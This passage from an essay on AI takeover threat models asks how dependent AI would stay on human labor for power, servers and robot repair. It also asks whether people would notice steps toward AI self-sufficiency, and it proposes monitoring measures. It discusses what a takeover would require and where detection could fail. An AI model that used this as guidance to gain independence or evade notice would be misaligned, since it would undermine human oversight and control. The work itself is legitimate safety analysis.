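The amount of computing power an AI needs matters most. A server with eight modern GPUs uses about 10 kilowatts. Scaled down from the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center, the server's power supply would need about 100 solar panels and 160 kilowatt-hours of batteries, roughly the storage in two or three electric cars. An AI that fits on one server could therefore do without the grid fairly easily, while one that needs the whole data center would depend on a million panels.

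Another reader doubted that a superintelligence would first appear on so little hardware. This reader expected that, more than a year before anyone could train one on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train an AI that could automate large parts of AI research. In that case, the first AI systems capable of a takeover would probably depend on large data centers, and the objection about power would apply to them.

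The two robots are another weak point in the example. Students have built $20,000 teleoperated robots that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, but repairing another robot is harder. If each robot breaks down after an average of 100 hours and the other needs ten hours to fix it, there is about a 10 percent chance that the second robot breaks down during any one repair, leaving neither able to work. On average, this would happen after 26 days. A few dozen robots would be much safer because they would almost never all break down at once, but they could still run out of parts.

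In a similar online discussion, one participant suggested that an AI would need at least a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level abilities. The participant thought assembling these within a year would be hard because robotics was not good enough, but that it would be easier once AI was more integrated into the economy.

### Will the gaps last?

Gaps that exist mainly because too few customers would buy the robot are less stable than gaps that exist because nobody knows how to build it. The $100 million development cost in the line-repair example is small compared with the cost of a two-gigawatt data center, which can be tens of billions of dollars. An AI company facing expensive delays from one kind of repair could pay to develop a robot itself.

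AI companies have much less reason to pay for complete independence from people. They profit from cheap and reliable computing, and keeping one mechanic on call for rare faults may be the cheapest way to provide it. An ordinary business earns nothing extra from a data center that could keep running after its customers were gone. The last gaps would therefore close mainly as a side effect of general-purpose robots, or because someone had an unusual reason to close them. Putting data centers in orbit is one legitimate reason.

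New equipment can also make a task too hard for robots that could do it before. For example, robots that can handle older racks may not be able to handle the dense cabling of GB300 racks. The number of people AI needs could therefore rise in some years even if the long-term trend is downward.

### Would people notice?

AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI testing whether it can make chips or run a power grid. Fabs and power plants are hard to hide, but a company that automates a fab for profit is also testing whether AI can run one. Investors would see the results and probably welcome them, so the automation could be fully visible without seeming like a threat.

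One commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans* joked that some people would help make AI systems that run on their own. Another pointed out that a hostile AI could offer useful designs with the same assurances as a friendly one. People would then have to judge the AI's goals, which AI Impacts considers much harder than spotting a chip factory.

Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most research and many robots are at work, while people still do some tasks throughout the stack. It would be unclear how hard those people were to replace. Public information about automation is already patchy, and much of it comes from the companies that make the robots. A video of a robot may not show whether a person is controlling it.

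Hours of human labor per unit of computing would be a better measure than the number of robots, if it included the work of remote operators and outside repair companies. Data center operators could also report how long a site ran without anyone entering it or controlling its robots, and which problem ended the run. As a trial, a data center might keep its technicians outside for a month and call them in only when necessary. Each call would identify a task that still needed people, such as work on a cooling pump.

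These measures might give years of warning if automation spreads through ordinary business, as Cotra expects. They would give little or no warning if Byrnes is right that superintelligence could arrive in a world much like today's. They could also miss a takeover that left people at work, since the amount of human labor might barely change.

AI's continued dependence on people is not proof of safety. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before putting alignment and control measures in place. She also suggests watching AI systems' behavior for steps toward greater self-sufficiency. A system that tried to take over in the near future would have to take such steps, and people might detect them even while it still needed human repair crews.
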